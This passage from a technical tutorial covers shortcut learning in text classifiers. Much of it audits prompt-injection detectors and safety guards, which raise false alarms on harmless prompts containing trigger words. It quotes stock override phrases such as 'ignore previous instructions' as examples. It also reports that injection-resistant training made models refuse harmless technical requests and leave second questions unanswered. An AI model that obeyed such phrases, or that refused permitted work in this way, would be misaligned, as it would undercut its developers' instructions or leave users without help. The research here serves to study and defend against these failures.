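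Checking calibration separately for texts with and without the cue doesn't solve the problem if the test set comes from the same source as the training data. As with the reviews that mention pizza, training fits the probabilities to the proportions of the labels in each group, so the predictions look well calibrated in both groups until those proportions change. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, describe the same effect in chest X-rays, where the cue for a collapsed lung is a chest drain, a tube doctors use to treat the condition. If the condition becomes equally common with and without a drain, the classifier is overconfident about it in patients with a drain and underconfident in the others.

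## Auditing safety filters for keyword reliance

Many applications put a classifier in front of a language model to block dangerous input. Several teams have tested the same filters for keyword reliance, so these filters make a good worked example of the methods in the earlier sections.

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone puts instructions in a text so that a language model will follow them instead of the developer's instructions. The text may be a user's message, or a web page, document or email that the application gives the model.

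A prompt-injection detector labels each input as an attack or as harmless. Attacks in training data tend to repeat stock phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", which ordinary requests seldom contain. Suppose "ignore" occurs in 30% of the attacks in a training set and 0.5% of the harmless texts. Then λ is log 60, or 4.1. If the content of a harmless question warrants a 5% probability of attack, the presence of the word raises that probability to 76%. The detector then wrongly flags the question as an attack, and the user's request fails.

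Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, tested a detector from deepset on 811 attacks and 418 harmless prompts. It caught every attack but also flagged 332 of the harmless prompts. Its accuracy was 73%, only seven points better than calling everything an attack. The detector flags too many harmless prompts, but these results don't identify what in the prompts triggers it.

### Harmless prompts built around trigger words

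NotInject, introduced in *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024), is a test set of 339 harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. Li and Liu ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in one of ordinary requests, then took the words that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise removed words with no real link to attacks. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless prompts using the remaining 113 trigger words. The set is split evenly among prompts with one, two and three trigger words.

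In 2024, an open detector from ProtectAI flagged 43% of the 339 prompts, Deepset's detector flagged 95%, and the first version of Meta's PromptGuard flagged 99%. One text that ProtectAI's detector mistook for an attack was a question about whether the user could ignore a warning in their code.

Li and Liu also describe a way to find trigger words without a collection of attacks. They give the detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and list the tokens it flags. No single token is an attack, so each flagged token is a candidate trigger word. The candidates still need testing in real sentences, because a token on its own is unlike anything in the training data.

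### One prompt in three versions

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, describe a direct test of whether such words cause false alarms. It uses three versions of each harmless prompt, as in this invented example:

- The original: "How do I update the settings?"
- The same prompt with a suspicious word: "How do I update the override settings?"
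- The same prompt with a technical term of similar length and the same part of speech: "How do I update the database settings?"

A detector that relies on the suspicious word should flag the second version far more often than the original or the third version, which is the matched control.

Li and colleagues report that the control words did not raise the rate of false alarms, but they give no figures for those words. Their main figures compare NotInject's 113 prompts that each contain three trigger words with nearly 4,000 ordinary harmless texts, and with the same 113 prompts after the trigger words were deleted. The table gives the percentage of texts that each detector flagged.

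| Detector | Ordinary texts | Trigger-word prompts | Same prompts, trigger words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 13.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1 | 58.5 | 47.7 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| FMOPS | 65.3 | 86.7 | 78.7 |
| Deepset | 65.9 | 87.6 | 86.7 |

### What the two comparisons support

The gaps of 40 and 49 points between the first two columns for ProtectAI and LakeraGuard combine the effects of several differences between the two sets of texts, though they seem to show strong keyword reliance. Li and colleagues describe the gaps as the effect of inserting a single trigger token, but the second set contains different prompts from the first, each with three trigger words. The sets may also differ in topic, length and style.

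Deleting the trigger words is a cleaner test because it compares each prompt with itself. ProtectAI's false alarms on the 113 prompts fell from 61 to 27, so the words accounted for more than half of them. LakeraGuard's false alarms fell only from 66 to 54. It still flagged the edited prompts about five times as often as the ordinary texts, so most of the original 49-point gap between its rates on the prompts and the ordinary texts must have another cause.

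A filter can rely on keywords even when the gap between sets is small. PromptGuard 2's gap is only four points, but deleting the trigger words reduced its false alarms from 13 to 2. It flagged few of these prompts, but the trigger words usually caused the flags it did raise.

Deepset's detector went from 99 false alarms to 98. It already flags two thirds of ordinary texts, and in Akhi's test it flagged every harmless prompt that combined a task, a document and an extra instruction, so it seems to react to something much broader than these words. FMOPS, which was barely more selective, was trained on the same public dataset as Deepset's detector.

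Deleting a keyword can also break a prompt's grammar, which could affect the answer in either direction. For example, "Can I ignore this warning in my code?" becomes "Can I this warning in my code?" A matched control would delete three neutral words from each prompt instead. Replacing "ignore" with "print" would keep the sentence grammatical but change the question.

Removing the trigger words also leaves the surrounding text, which GPT-4o-mini generated to fit them. A prompt written around "override" may therefore still be about system permissions after that word is removed, and LakeraGuard's 54 remaining false alarms could still come from reliance on other words.

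The published totals also leave the size of the random error unclear. LakeraGuard's net change of 12 prompts gives p = 0.0005 in McNemar's test if 12 became harmless and none became suspicious, but p of about 0.11 if 30 changed in one direction and 18 in the other. An audit should report how many prompts changed in each direction.

LakeraGuard's result also differs from the one in 2024, when it flagged 42 of the 339 NotInject prompts. Even if all 42 had been among the 113 prompts with three trigger words, the rate would have been 37%, well below the 58.5% reported in 2026, so the choice of subset can't explain the difference. LakeraGuard is a commercial service, and the company may have changed the model or its threshold, or the two teams may have used different settings. Anyone who depends on such a service should repeat the audit regularly and record the date and settings.

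### Models trained to resist injection

Another defence is to train the language model itself to follow its developer's instructions and ignore instructions in the data it processes. Li and colleagues tested two such methods, StruQ and SecAlign, on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B by asking each model whether the 113 trigger-word prompts were injections. Llama wrongly flagged 7% before the training, 12% after StruQ and 16% after SecAlign. Mistral's rate rose from 3% to 15% after StruQ but fell to zero after SecAlign. These changes are much smaller than the gaps for ProtectAI and LakeraGuard.

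The same methods did more damage in another test. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) used 61 harmless technical texts with phrases such as "override timeout settings". The original models refused none of them. After StruQ training, Llama refused 70.5% and Mistral 54.5%. After SecAlign training, Llama refused 24.6% and Mistral 36.1%. The test did not include versions of the texts without the security terms, so these refusals may have other causes, including a general tendency to refuse.

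Li and Zhao report a refusal rate of 0.2% for Meta SecAlign, a later defence, and 0.6% for its base model. Neither figure can come from a set of 61 texts, because a single refusal would be 1.6%. The low rate is encouraging, but it isn't directly comparable with the others.

### Refusing whatever comes second

Injected instructions often come after the legitimate ones, so a model may learn to ignore instructions at the end of a prompt. To test this, Li and colleagues put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and asked models to answer both. The table gives the percentage of MMLU questions that each model left unanswered.

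| Model | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3, StruQ | 6.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 3.5 | 34.0 |
| Mistral, no defence | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4 | 62.2 |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1 | 89.6 |

The Llama results are hard to interpret because of the prompt's format. The first question was in the user's message and the second was in a separate "input" field. StruQ trains models to give the instruction field priority over the data field, and SecAlign builds on the same idea. A model that doesn't answer a question in the input field may therefore be behaving roughly as its developers intended, even though it was told in the system message to answer both.

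This explanation doesn't apply to Mistral because its prompt had both questions in the same field. In another test with five questions per prompt, the undefended Mistral kept answering throughout, while the StruQ version's response rate fell sharply from the second question on. These results are good evidence of a position effect in Mistral.

The researchers counted a question as refused whenever they could not extract an answer, so the refusal figures include formatting errors and answers that stopped early. On the harder GPQA science questions, undefended Mistral was counted as refusing 24% of the first questions, more than either defended version. Presenting every pair in both orders and separating explicit refusals from missing answers would make the test more precise.

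A developer can check for a position shortcut before training by measuring how well an instruction's position alone predicts its label. Akhi built a dataset in which both harmless and malicious instructions appear inside and after a quoted document. A rule that labels everything inside the quoted document an attack is right for 54.4% of these prompts, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### The missing comparison between topics

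Li and colleagues also proposed a test of whether defence training makes models worse on unfamiliar topics. It would compare harmless tasks on topics that appear in the defence's training data with similar tasks on topics that do not. They compared the models' average accuracy on three exam benchmarks before and after the training, but did not split the tasks by topic in this way. Llama's accuracy fell from 31.6% to 12.8% with StruQ and to 22.4% with SecAlign. Mistral's fell from 23.3% to 12.1% with StruQ and to 10.1% with SecAlign.

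Three of these four lower scores match the averages from the two-question test. Those three scores probably come from the same runs. If so, the losses include the unanswered second questions and are not separate evidence about topics.

The first questions are more informative because position can't explain a loss there. On MMLU, Llama's accuracy on first questions fell from 68% to 60% with StruQ and 55% with SecAlign. Mistral's fell from 45.5% to about 30% with each. Unfamiliar topics or general damage from fine-tuning could be responsible. Only the proposed comparison, with familiar topics as the control, would distinguish between these causes.

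### More trigger words and other vocabularies

General safety guards look for harmful requests of all kinds, so attack phrases should matter less to them. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) ran eight of these guards on NotInject and counted false alarms by the number of trigger words. They also used PHTest, an over-refusal test of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito.

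| Guard | One trigger word (of 113) | Two (of 113) | Three (of 113) | False alarms on PHTest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 2 | 6 | 12 | 27 to 72 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 1 | 4 | 20 to 32 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 3 | 23 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| NemoGuard | 0 | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| ShieldGemma | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 to 10 |

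The ranges cover different sizes of the same guard. For most guards, false alarms rise with the number of trigger words, but only Granite's increase is clearly larger than chance would produce. The three sets also contain different prompts, so the comparison does not measure the effect of adding a word to a given prompt.

WildGuard flagged at most 3% of the prompts in any NotInject set but 23% of those in PHTest. Its false alarms depend on the kind of trigger words in the prompt, so a filter that does well on one list may do badly on another. An audit should use words from the subject the filter covers and, where possible, from its training data.

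A filter that blocks nothing also scores well on a test made only of harmless prompts. The largest ShieldGemma let through 98% of the prompts in PHTest, but on XSTest, which also contains unsafe prompts, its F1 was 0.41, compared with 0.95 for WildGuard. LLaDA-Guard, a generative classifier built by Lek and colleagues, had no false alarms on NotInject. Its F1 on XSTest was 0.89, so it was not letting everything through.

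### Harmless prompts from public sources

Prompts that a language model writes around a list of words may not resemble what users type. Shire and Kim (2026) therefore collected 872 harmless prompts for *PIDS-Bench* from three public collections of conversations and instructions, choosing those about security, system prompts and similar topics. They added 600 harmless prompts written to resemble attacks. Two annotators judged whether each of 200 prompts from the combined set was harmless, and they disagreed on one.

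They trained three detectors on the same data, then tested them on held-out texts from that data and on both sets of harmless prompts.

| Detector | F1 on held-out texts | False alarms, held-out texts (%) | False alarms, public prompts (%) | False alarms, written prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on TF-IDF | 0.966 | 5.1 | 46.2 | 33.2 |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 2.5 | 46.1 | 48.4 |
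| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.988 | 1.2 | 31.4 | 48.1 |

As with jailbreak detection, the words-only baseline performs close to the language models in-distribution. DeBERTa-v3 does better than the baseline on the public prompts but worse on the written ones. The public prompts are deliberately difficult, so these results don't imply that a third of ordinary users would get a false alarm. Even the 1.2% false-alarm rate on held-out texts can be a problem. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, the detector will raise about 12 false alarms for each attack it catches.

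A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem. In one run, DeBERTa-v3 gave 32% of the harmless prompts a score of at least 0.9. No threshold kept both F1 at 0.95 or more and the false-alarm rate on public prompts at 10% or less. At that F1, DeBERTa-v3's lowest false-alarm rate averaged 22.6%.

Shire and Kim offer two kinds of evidence that vocabulary is responsible. The first is that a simple list of keywords and patterns flagged 23% of the harmless prompts but only 3.5% of the attacks in the held-out texts. This is weak evidence about the trained detectors, because the researchers had selected or written those harmless prompts to contain such vocabulary.

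The weights of the baseline, a logistic regression, are more informative. "Disregard", "instructions", "hidden" and "system" all had large weights towards "attack". The baseline gave a 72% probability of being an attack to a harmless question about why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" would be risky in a legal research tool, and 85% to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists such attacks. The weights explain these errors, but those of DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3 may have other causes.

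Sentence patterns seem to matter too. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 59% of the public prompts that contained constructions such as "act as a" or "imagine you are", and 25% of the rest. The difference also appeared among prompts from a single source. Testing edited versions of the prompts would show whether the wording itself is the cause.

Results from external detectors show why false-alarm rates need to be reported together with detection rates. PromptGuard 2 flagged only 15% of the harmless prompts, but it also caught only 37% of the attacks in the held-out texts. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) shows that surface cues can also make guards miss harmful content.

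The source of the harmless test prompts matters most after someone has tried to fix the detector, because a developer who tests only on written prompts could wrongly conclude that the problem is solved. Shire and Kim retrained DeBERTa-v3 with 419 extra harmless prompts that contain security vocabulary. Its false-alarm rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the written prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public ones. DistilBERT's rate fell from 48.4% to 1.2% on the written prompts and from 46.1% to 39.0% on the public ones.

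## Reducing reliance on shortcuts

Shire and Kim's retrained detector handled one set of harmless prompts correctly but still failed on another, so a repair can improve a test score without removing the classifier's reliance on shortcuts. Developers should test a repair on conflicting inputs from a source they didn't use to make it. The choice of repair depends on whether the developer controls the training data, the training procedure, or only the finished model.

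### Balancing the cue against the label

A developer who controls the training data can stop a known cue from predicting the label by counting the texts with each combination of cue and label, then removing texts until the cue is equally common in every class. The term λ in the log-odds formula is then zero, so the cue alone does not help a model fit the data.

This can be expensive. To make negation words as rare in MultiNLI's contradictions as in its entailments, a developer would have to keep only about 1,300 of the 11,158 contradictions that contain one. Weighting avoids the waste. Each text with cue value s and label y counts in the loss with weight

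w(s, y) = P(s) P(y) / P(s, y).

Without the neutral pairs, the weight is about 4.2 for an entailment with a negation word and 0.57 for a contradiction with one. These weights stop mattering once the model has memorised the 1,521 exceptions, as BERT did in Sagawa and colleagues' experiment, because the loss on those exceptions is then close to zero at any weight. Early stopping or a strong penalty on large model parameters helps to prevent this.

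When the cue is known, balancing the training data can work very well. Matton and colleagues fine-tuned six models to tell attorneys from paralegals, using biographies in which 95% of the attorneys and 5% of the paralegals were men. With the proportions reversed in the test set, the average AUROC was 0.378, compared with 0.945 after training on balanced data. The original training split had only 173 biographies of male paralegals, too few for a balanced set of useful size, so the researchers had a language model change the gender in other biographies.

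Balancing groups requires a cue label for every training text. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) cites work in which balancing only the classes also improved results on small groups. Class balancing needs no cue labels, but it has no effect when the classes are already equal in size.

### Filtering out easy texts

If nobody knows the cue, a developer can train a simple classifier and discard the texts it gets right. Dataset builders have used a version of this, called adversarial filtering, to make benchmarks harder, but the effect did not last. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) reports that larger models raised accuracy from 59% to 86% on SWAG and from 47% to 93% on HellaSWAG, two tests of common sense, within a year or two of the first scores.

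Filtering a training set can make the model worse. In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang (2019) removed every MultiNLI pair that a bag-of-words classifier labelled correctly and trained BERT on the rest. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 84.5% to 54.9%. On the lexical-overlap part of HANS, its F1 was 66.4 for non-entailment and 5.4 for entailment, close to the 66.7 and 0 that a model would score by always answering "not entailed".

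The filter had probably reversed the cue instead of removing it. If the simple classifier predicts entailment whenever the sentences share many words, and its correct answers are discarded, the only high-overlap pairs left are those that are not entailed, so overlap then predicts the opposite label. It is safer to discard just enough of the easy texts to bring λ to zero, or to give them less weight.

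### Adding edited pairs

Instead of removing texts that follow a cue, a developer can add texts that break it. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to rewrite film reviews in three steps:

1. Change the review so that the opposite label applies.
2. Keep it coherent.
3. Change nothing that does not need changing.

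The researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%. Words that the workers had no reason to change, such as "horror" or "romantic", now occur in both a positive and a negative version of the same review, so they no longer predict the label. This happens for every irrelevant word, so nobody has to identify them.

The table gives accuracy on original and revised test reviews. The linear classifier uses TF-IDF counts.

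| Training reviews | Linear, original (%) | Linear, revised (%) | BERT, original (%) | BERT, revised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,700 original and their revisions | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 19,000 original | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 original and 1,700 revisions | 87.8 | 76.2 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

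The second and third rows are the fair comparison because they have equal numbers of reviews. Including revised reviews in the training data lowered scores on original reviews by one or two points and raised the linear classifier's score on revised ones by 33 points. The edited pairs taught that classifier to count the right words, but it still ignores their order.

The revised test reviews also came from the same group of workers as the revised training reviews, so they share the workers' habits. BERT could tell original from revised reviews 77% of the time. Results on text from other sources are better evidence, and the gains there were smaller. With the training set held at 3,400 reviews, including revisions raised BERT's accuracy by 5.1 points on Amazon reviews, 3.6 on Twitter posts and 4.1 on Yelp reviews.

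Kaushik and colleagues did the same for SNLI, with workers revising either the premise or the hypothesis. BERT trained on 8,300 pairs that included revisions scored 64.6% on pairs with a revised premise, compared with 44.6% for BERT trained on the same number of original pairs. The first model lost four points on ordinary SNLI. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on the mixed data scored 44.0% on SNLI, down from 60.2%, so the hypothesis alone had become much less informative.

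Workers took about five minutes to edit each review, and the two datasets cost $10,778. A language model can now write such edits for far less money, but its edits need the same checks as those used for testing. Small edits may also be too uniform. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to rewrite reviews more freely, and in some settings these rewrites improved a sentiment classifier more than the human edits did.

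### Can a dataset be fully balanced?

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing the training data can never remove all the misleading correlations. Their toy training set has four reviews: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can memorise the four word pairs, and it will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

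Balancing pairs of words too would leave nothing to learn in this dataset, because each two-word review would have to occur with both labels. Real data would also have no signal left if every combination of words up to the length of the longest text were balanced. The researchers leave open whether some intermediate degree of balancing would remove all the harmful correlations and keep the useful ones.

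They also doubt that such a dataset would be desirable. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader with no other information should assume so. A model trained on data balanced to remove this association would lack a sensible default. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which developers have reason to suppress even when the stereotypes predict the label.

This is a strong argument against trying to balance everything, but it hardly applies to balancing one greeting or one publisher's name. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some correlations and can improve generalisation. They suggest instead training on more texts with negation, sarcasm and metaphor, and letting a classifier abstain. They gave a RoBERTa sentiment model a sentence saying only that a film was, "to my great surprise", different from what the writer had expected. The model classified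 it as positive with 99.99% confidence.

### Product of experts

A developer who controls training can leave the data alone and change the loss. In a product of experts, a deliberately limited model accounts for the cue so that the main model doesn't have to. He and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Train a simple model on the suspect information only, such as the bag of words or the hypothesis without its premise.
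2. Freeze it.
3. Train the main model on the whole text, adding the two models' log-probabilities before computing the loss.
4. Discard the simple model and classify with the main model alone.

In step 3 the combined prediction is

log p(y | x) = log p_simple(y | x) + log p_main(y | x) − log Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose there are two labels, and the simple model gives 95% to the label that the cue suggests, which is correct for 95% of the texts. The main model starts by giving each label 50%. Each text shifts the main model's log-odds toward the correct label in proportion to 1 minus the predicted probability of that label. In ordinary training, this amount is 0.5 for every text, so the texts that follow the cue outweigh the few exceptions. When training uses the product of the two models' predictions, the amount is 0.05 for a text that follows the cue and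 0.95 for an exception. The total shifts from the two groups are then equal and opposite (0.95 × 0.05 and 0.05 × 0.95), so the cue has no net effect on the main model.

The table gives the results for BERT with three different simple models. The HANS columns show F1 for the non-entailed pairs.

| Training | MultiNLI accuracy (%) | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
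| Ordinary | 84.5 | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 |
| Product with hypothesis-only model | 84.3 | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 |
| Product with bag-of-words model | 82.1 | 75.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 |
| Product with hand-built overlap features | 81.7 | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 |

The gains are large for a loss of at most three points. As expected, the model built around word overlap helped most on subsequences and constituents. But the hypothesis-only model, which has no information about overlap, did best on the lexical-overlap pairs, so the intended mechanism doesn't explain all of the gains. Longer training is one possible cause, because He et al. trained BERT for eight passes with the product and four without it, and Bandel et al. later found that longer training alone improves BERT on HANS. Training BERT for eight passes without the product would separate the two effects.

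The main difficulty is choosing a simple model that captures the cue and little else. *DBR* (2025) builds one from a single-layer network trained for one pass on 1,000 to 3,000 examples. If the simple model is too good, the main model learns to leave out legitimate evidence. When He and colleagues tried the method on an older network that ignores word order, using a bag-of-words model as the simple model, the network's MultiNLI accuracy fell from 72.2% to 56.3%, because the simple model already accounted for nearly everything the network could learn. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019), which developed a similar method in parallel, points out that such cues are tied to features essential to the task, so deleting those features is not an alternative.

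The method also needs some training texts for which the cue is wrong. If the cue is right for every text and the simple model predicts every label with complete certainty, the main model receives zero gradient and learns nothing. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* uses the name "product of experts" for a different method, which gives less weight to any example on which the simple model is confident, even when it is wrong.

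### Protecting the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues' group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with that of the worst group. The groups are the combinations of cue and label, and training minimises

max over groups g of (average loss on g).

The group with the highest loss gets the most weight in the next update. Nguyen (2022) notes in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* that this method needs a group label for every training example and can overfit small groups without strong regularisation. Once the loss is near zero in every group, the weighting no longer has a worst group to prioritise.

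*Just Train Twice* (2021) avoids labelling the groups in the training set. The developer trains an ordinary, regularised model, lists the training texts it gets wrong, and trains a second model with extra weight on those texts. This assumes that a model which relies on a cue will fail mostly on the exceptions to it. A much smaller validation set with group labels is enough to choose settings such as how long to train the first model. If that model trains for too long, it memorises the exceptions and the list becomes useless. The list will also contain mislabelled texts, which then get extra weight.

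Nguyen's alternative learns the representation from one part of the training data and retrains the final classification layer on a separate part, so that the layer learns from texts the rest of the network has not memorised. It consistently compared well with both other methods on image and text benchmarks.

Some newer methods act on the model's representations. *CURE* (2025) uses contrastive training to adjust how strongly these representations reflect a biased concept, and reports an F1 score on IMDB about ten points higher than that of an ordinary RoBERTa. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) looks for an unwanted factor, such as political slant, in the weights of an ordinary LoRA run. It then repeats the fine-tuning while blocking any new reliance on that factor. It keeps what the pretrained model had already learned about the factor,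 because the task may need it.

### Stating the intended rule in words

With only a few hundred examples, the data may contain no exceptions at all, although a developer could explain the difference in a sentence. Matton and colleagues and the group methods have no use for such a sentence, but Gao and colleagues turn it into part of the loss. The developer writes one statement of the intended rule and one of the misleading rule. Each training example then appears three times: as it is, with the intended rule in front, and with the misleading rule in front. The loss is

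L = L₀ + a(L₊ − bL₋),

where L₀, L₊ and L₋ are the losses on the correct answer in the three versions. The minus sign penalises the model for reaching the correct answer when told to follow the misleading rule. In the main experiments b was 0.1, and a was between 0.3 and 1. The rules do not appear in the prompt at test time.

A synthetic task shows the effect most clearly. In all 200 training examples, the answer is both the first number plus 2 and the second number minus 2, so the examples fit either rule. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model followed the intended rule in 65% of test cases when that rule used the first number and 35% when it used the second. Training with the stated rules and the extra loss terms raised these figures to 96% and 100%. Placing the intended rule before the training examples, without the extra loss terms, gave 54% and 52%. Naming the feature helped more in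 the feature-strength experiment, but here the test prompt did not include the rule.

The results on real text are more modest. For toxic comments that mention gender, the macro F1 of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.761 to 0.864 and that of Qwen 2.5 7B from 0.707 to 0.817. Much of this gain did not depend on subtracting a loss. Training Llama on the same three versions with all losses added gave 0.833, and stating both rules in a single instruction gave Qwen 0.807, though it lowered Llama's score to 0.723. On the non-entailed HANS pairs, Llama rose from 39.2% to 47.5% and Qwen from 45.1% to 50.3%, both still about chance.

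The wording of the rules affects the model's score. Llama scored 0.852 on the toxicity task with a ten-word rule about insults and attacks, but 0.827 and 0.820 with two longer pairs of rules, about stereotypes and about quotation. The rule about stereotypes fixed one error but created another, because it classed other kinds of toxicity as not toxic.

### Training on several classification tasks

Training a classifier on one task doesn't teach it to use its instructions, because they are the same in every example. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models to answer a classification question with a single token. A model trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks also flagged chemical harm and misinformation, which its prompt did not cover. When the question was changed to whether the user was French,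 the model still answered "yes" for harmful conversations of the kind it was trained on.

Further training on general instructions largely fixed both failures and only slightly reduced accuracy on the original task. The instruction data contained about 800 million answer tokens and the classification data 3,000, so the classification task had little influence on training when the two were mixed. Doing all the classification training first, or giving its examples more weight, preserved the benefit.

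Training on one task can improve performance on another, a benefit worth preserving. Training only on cyberattack requests improved detection of AI agents taking dangerous actions nobody requested by 75% as much as training directly on that detection task. When each example had its own prompt, adding cyberattack data still helped even when it outnumbered the agents' transcripts 14 to 1. Training on less similar tasks helped less. These results support this kind of training as a way to make a model follow its prompt. However, the experiments measured transfer between tasks, not reliance on particular words, so a separate test is needed to determine whether the training also weakens a cue within a task.

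### Editing the weights of a finished model

Someone who has a fine-tuned model and its base model, but no data, can try to remove the shortcut from the difference between their weights. *Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) uses singular value decomposition to split each matrix of weight differences into directions ranked by size, and keeps only the largest. The hypothesis is that fine-tuning stores the task mainly in the large directions and the shortcut in the small ones. This method narrowed the accuracy gap between groups for every model and dataset tested, by up to a factor of five on CivilComments, and lowered accuracy by less than two points.

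If the fine-tuning data taught only the shortcut, the large directions contain it too, and removing directions only moves the model back towards its base version. The other option for someone with access to the weights is to switch off attention heads, as Eshuijs and colleagues did, but this requires texts that differ in a known cue.

### Averaging over edited copies

Matton and colleagues developed a method for people who can only query the model. It has four steps:

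1. List the values the cue can take.
2. Rewrite each new text once for every value, leaving the rest unchanged.
3. Classify all the versions.
4. Average the predicted probabilities.

The original cue no longer affects the result, because every text now contributes every value.

They tested this on the occupation task and on grading solutions to mathematics problems. In the grading task, the cue was a closing sentence in which the user called the solution correct, called it incorrect, or expressed uncertainty. In the training data, the user called 95% of the wrong solutions and 5% of the right ones incorrect. The researchers used six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. They tested each without fine-tuning, and after fine-tuning it to predict either all the tokens of the prompt and answer or only the label. In the test set, they reversed the link between the cue and the label.

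| Average AUROC, cue reversed | Uncorrected | Equal weights | Selected weights | Trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, all tokens | 0.062 | 0.700 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Occupation, all tokens | 0.271 | 0.913 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Maths, label only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Occupation, label only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Maths, no fine-tuning | 0.113 | 0.609 | 0.609 | – |
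| Occupation, no fine-tuning | 0.762 | 0.792 | 0.792 | – |

The correction turned rankings that were almost completely backwards into useful ones without any labels. On occupations, it matched or came close to balanced training. On maths, it beat balanced training in the all-token setting but fell 0.115 short of the best maths grader in the table, which was trained on balanced data with the label-only loss.

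Equal weights preserve the ranking because of the way the cue enters the log-odds. If c is a text's log-odds from content alone and σ converts log-odds into a probability, the average over k cue values is

[σ(c + λ(s₁)) + … + σ(c + λ(sₖ))] / k.

The λ terms are the same for every text and each σ rises with c, so a text with stronger content always gets a higher average. The AUROC therefore equals that of an ideal classifier that ignores the cue.

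Averaging the model's predictions with and without "pizza" ranks the two reviews from the start correctly, but the averaged probabilities are far too close to 0.5. The reviews' content warranted probabilities of 0.20 and 0.80 of being positive. The model gives the less favourable review 0.83 or 0.01, depending on whether "pizza" is present, which averages to 0.42. The other review averages 0.58.

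With three cue values, the error can also favour one class. In the maths data, "correct" and "unsure" both raised the odds of a right solution by a factor of 19, and only "incorrect" lowered them. A solution with a content-based probability of 0.20 therefore gets an average of (0.83 + 0.83 + 0.01)/3, or 0.56, and is classified as correct. This may be why equal weights gave the all-token maths graders an AUROC of 0.700 but an accuracy of only 52%. Anyone who uses the method to make decisions should set a new threshold on a small labelled sample.

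For the average to give the right probabilities, each version must be weighted by the chance that a training text with that content had that cue value. For the less favourable review, the weights are 0.23 with "pizza" and 0.77 without, and the weighted average is exactly 0.20. Matton and colleagues estimate these weights from the probability the model assigns to each edited text. This works only if the model has learned to predict both the texts and the labels. In the occupation task, when the model was trained to predict only the labels, the estimated weights gave an AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.945 for equal weights.

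Three checks that need no labels determine the selected weights in the table. The method uses the estimated weights only if changing the cue noticeably shifts the log-odds, the weights are not concentrated on one value, and they vary with the content in the expected direction. Otherwise it uses equal weights. On occupations with all-token training, this reduced the calibration error from 0.176 to 0.051.

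Deleting the cue is simpler and did almost as well. With the opinion removed, the all-token maths graders scored 0.659, and with all signs of gender removed, the occupation classifiers scored 0.919. Deletion takes one query per text instead of two or three, so it is worth trying first.

All of this requires knowing the cue and its possible values in advance, though an automated search like Ravuru and Srivastava's can propose candidates. The edits must also leave the content unchanged. That was easy for the opinion sentences, which a program could swap, and harder for the biographies, which Claude Opus rewrote and Claude Sonnet checked. At least 456 of the 582 test biographies had already been edited the same way to reverse the cue, so real biographies might be harder to edit without changing their content.

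### Choosing a remedy, or none

Removing a cue lowers performance if the cue still predicts the label. When Matton and colleagues tested the all-token models with the cue as it was in training, correction lowered AUROC from 0.961 to 0.725 for the maths graders and from 0.988 to 0.921 for occupations. When the cue was unrelated to the label, the corrected models did better on both tasks (0.725 against 0.563 for maths and 0.924 against 0.747 for occupations). Whether to remove a cue therefore depends on how likely it is to stop predicting the label and on who would be affected by the resulting errors. For gender and similar attributes, fairness can be a reason to remove the cue even if it would remain predictive.

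| Situation | What to do | What it requires | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
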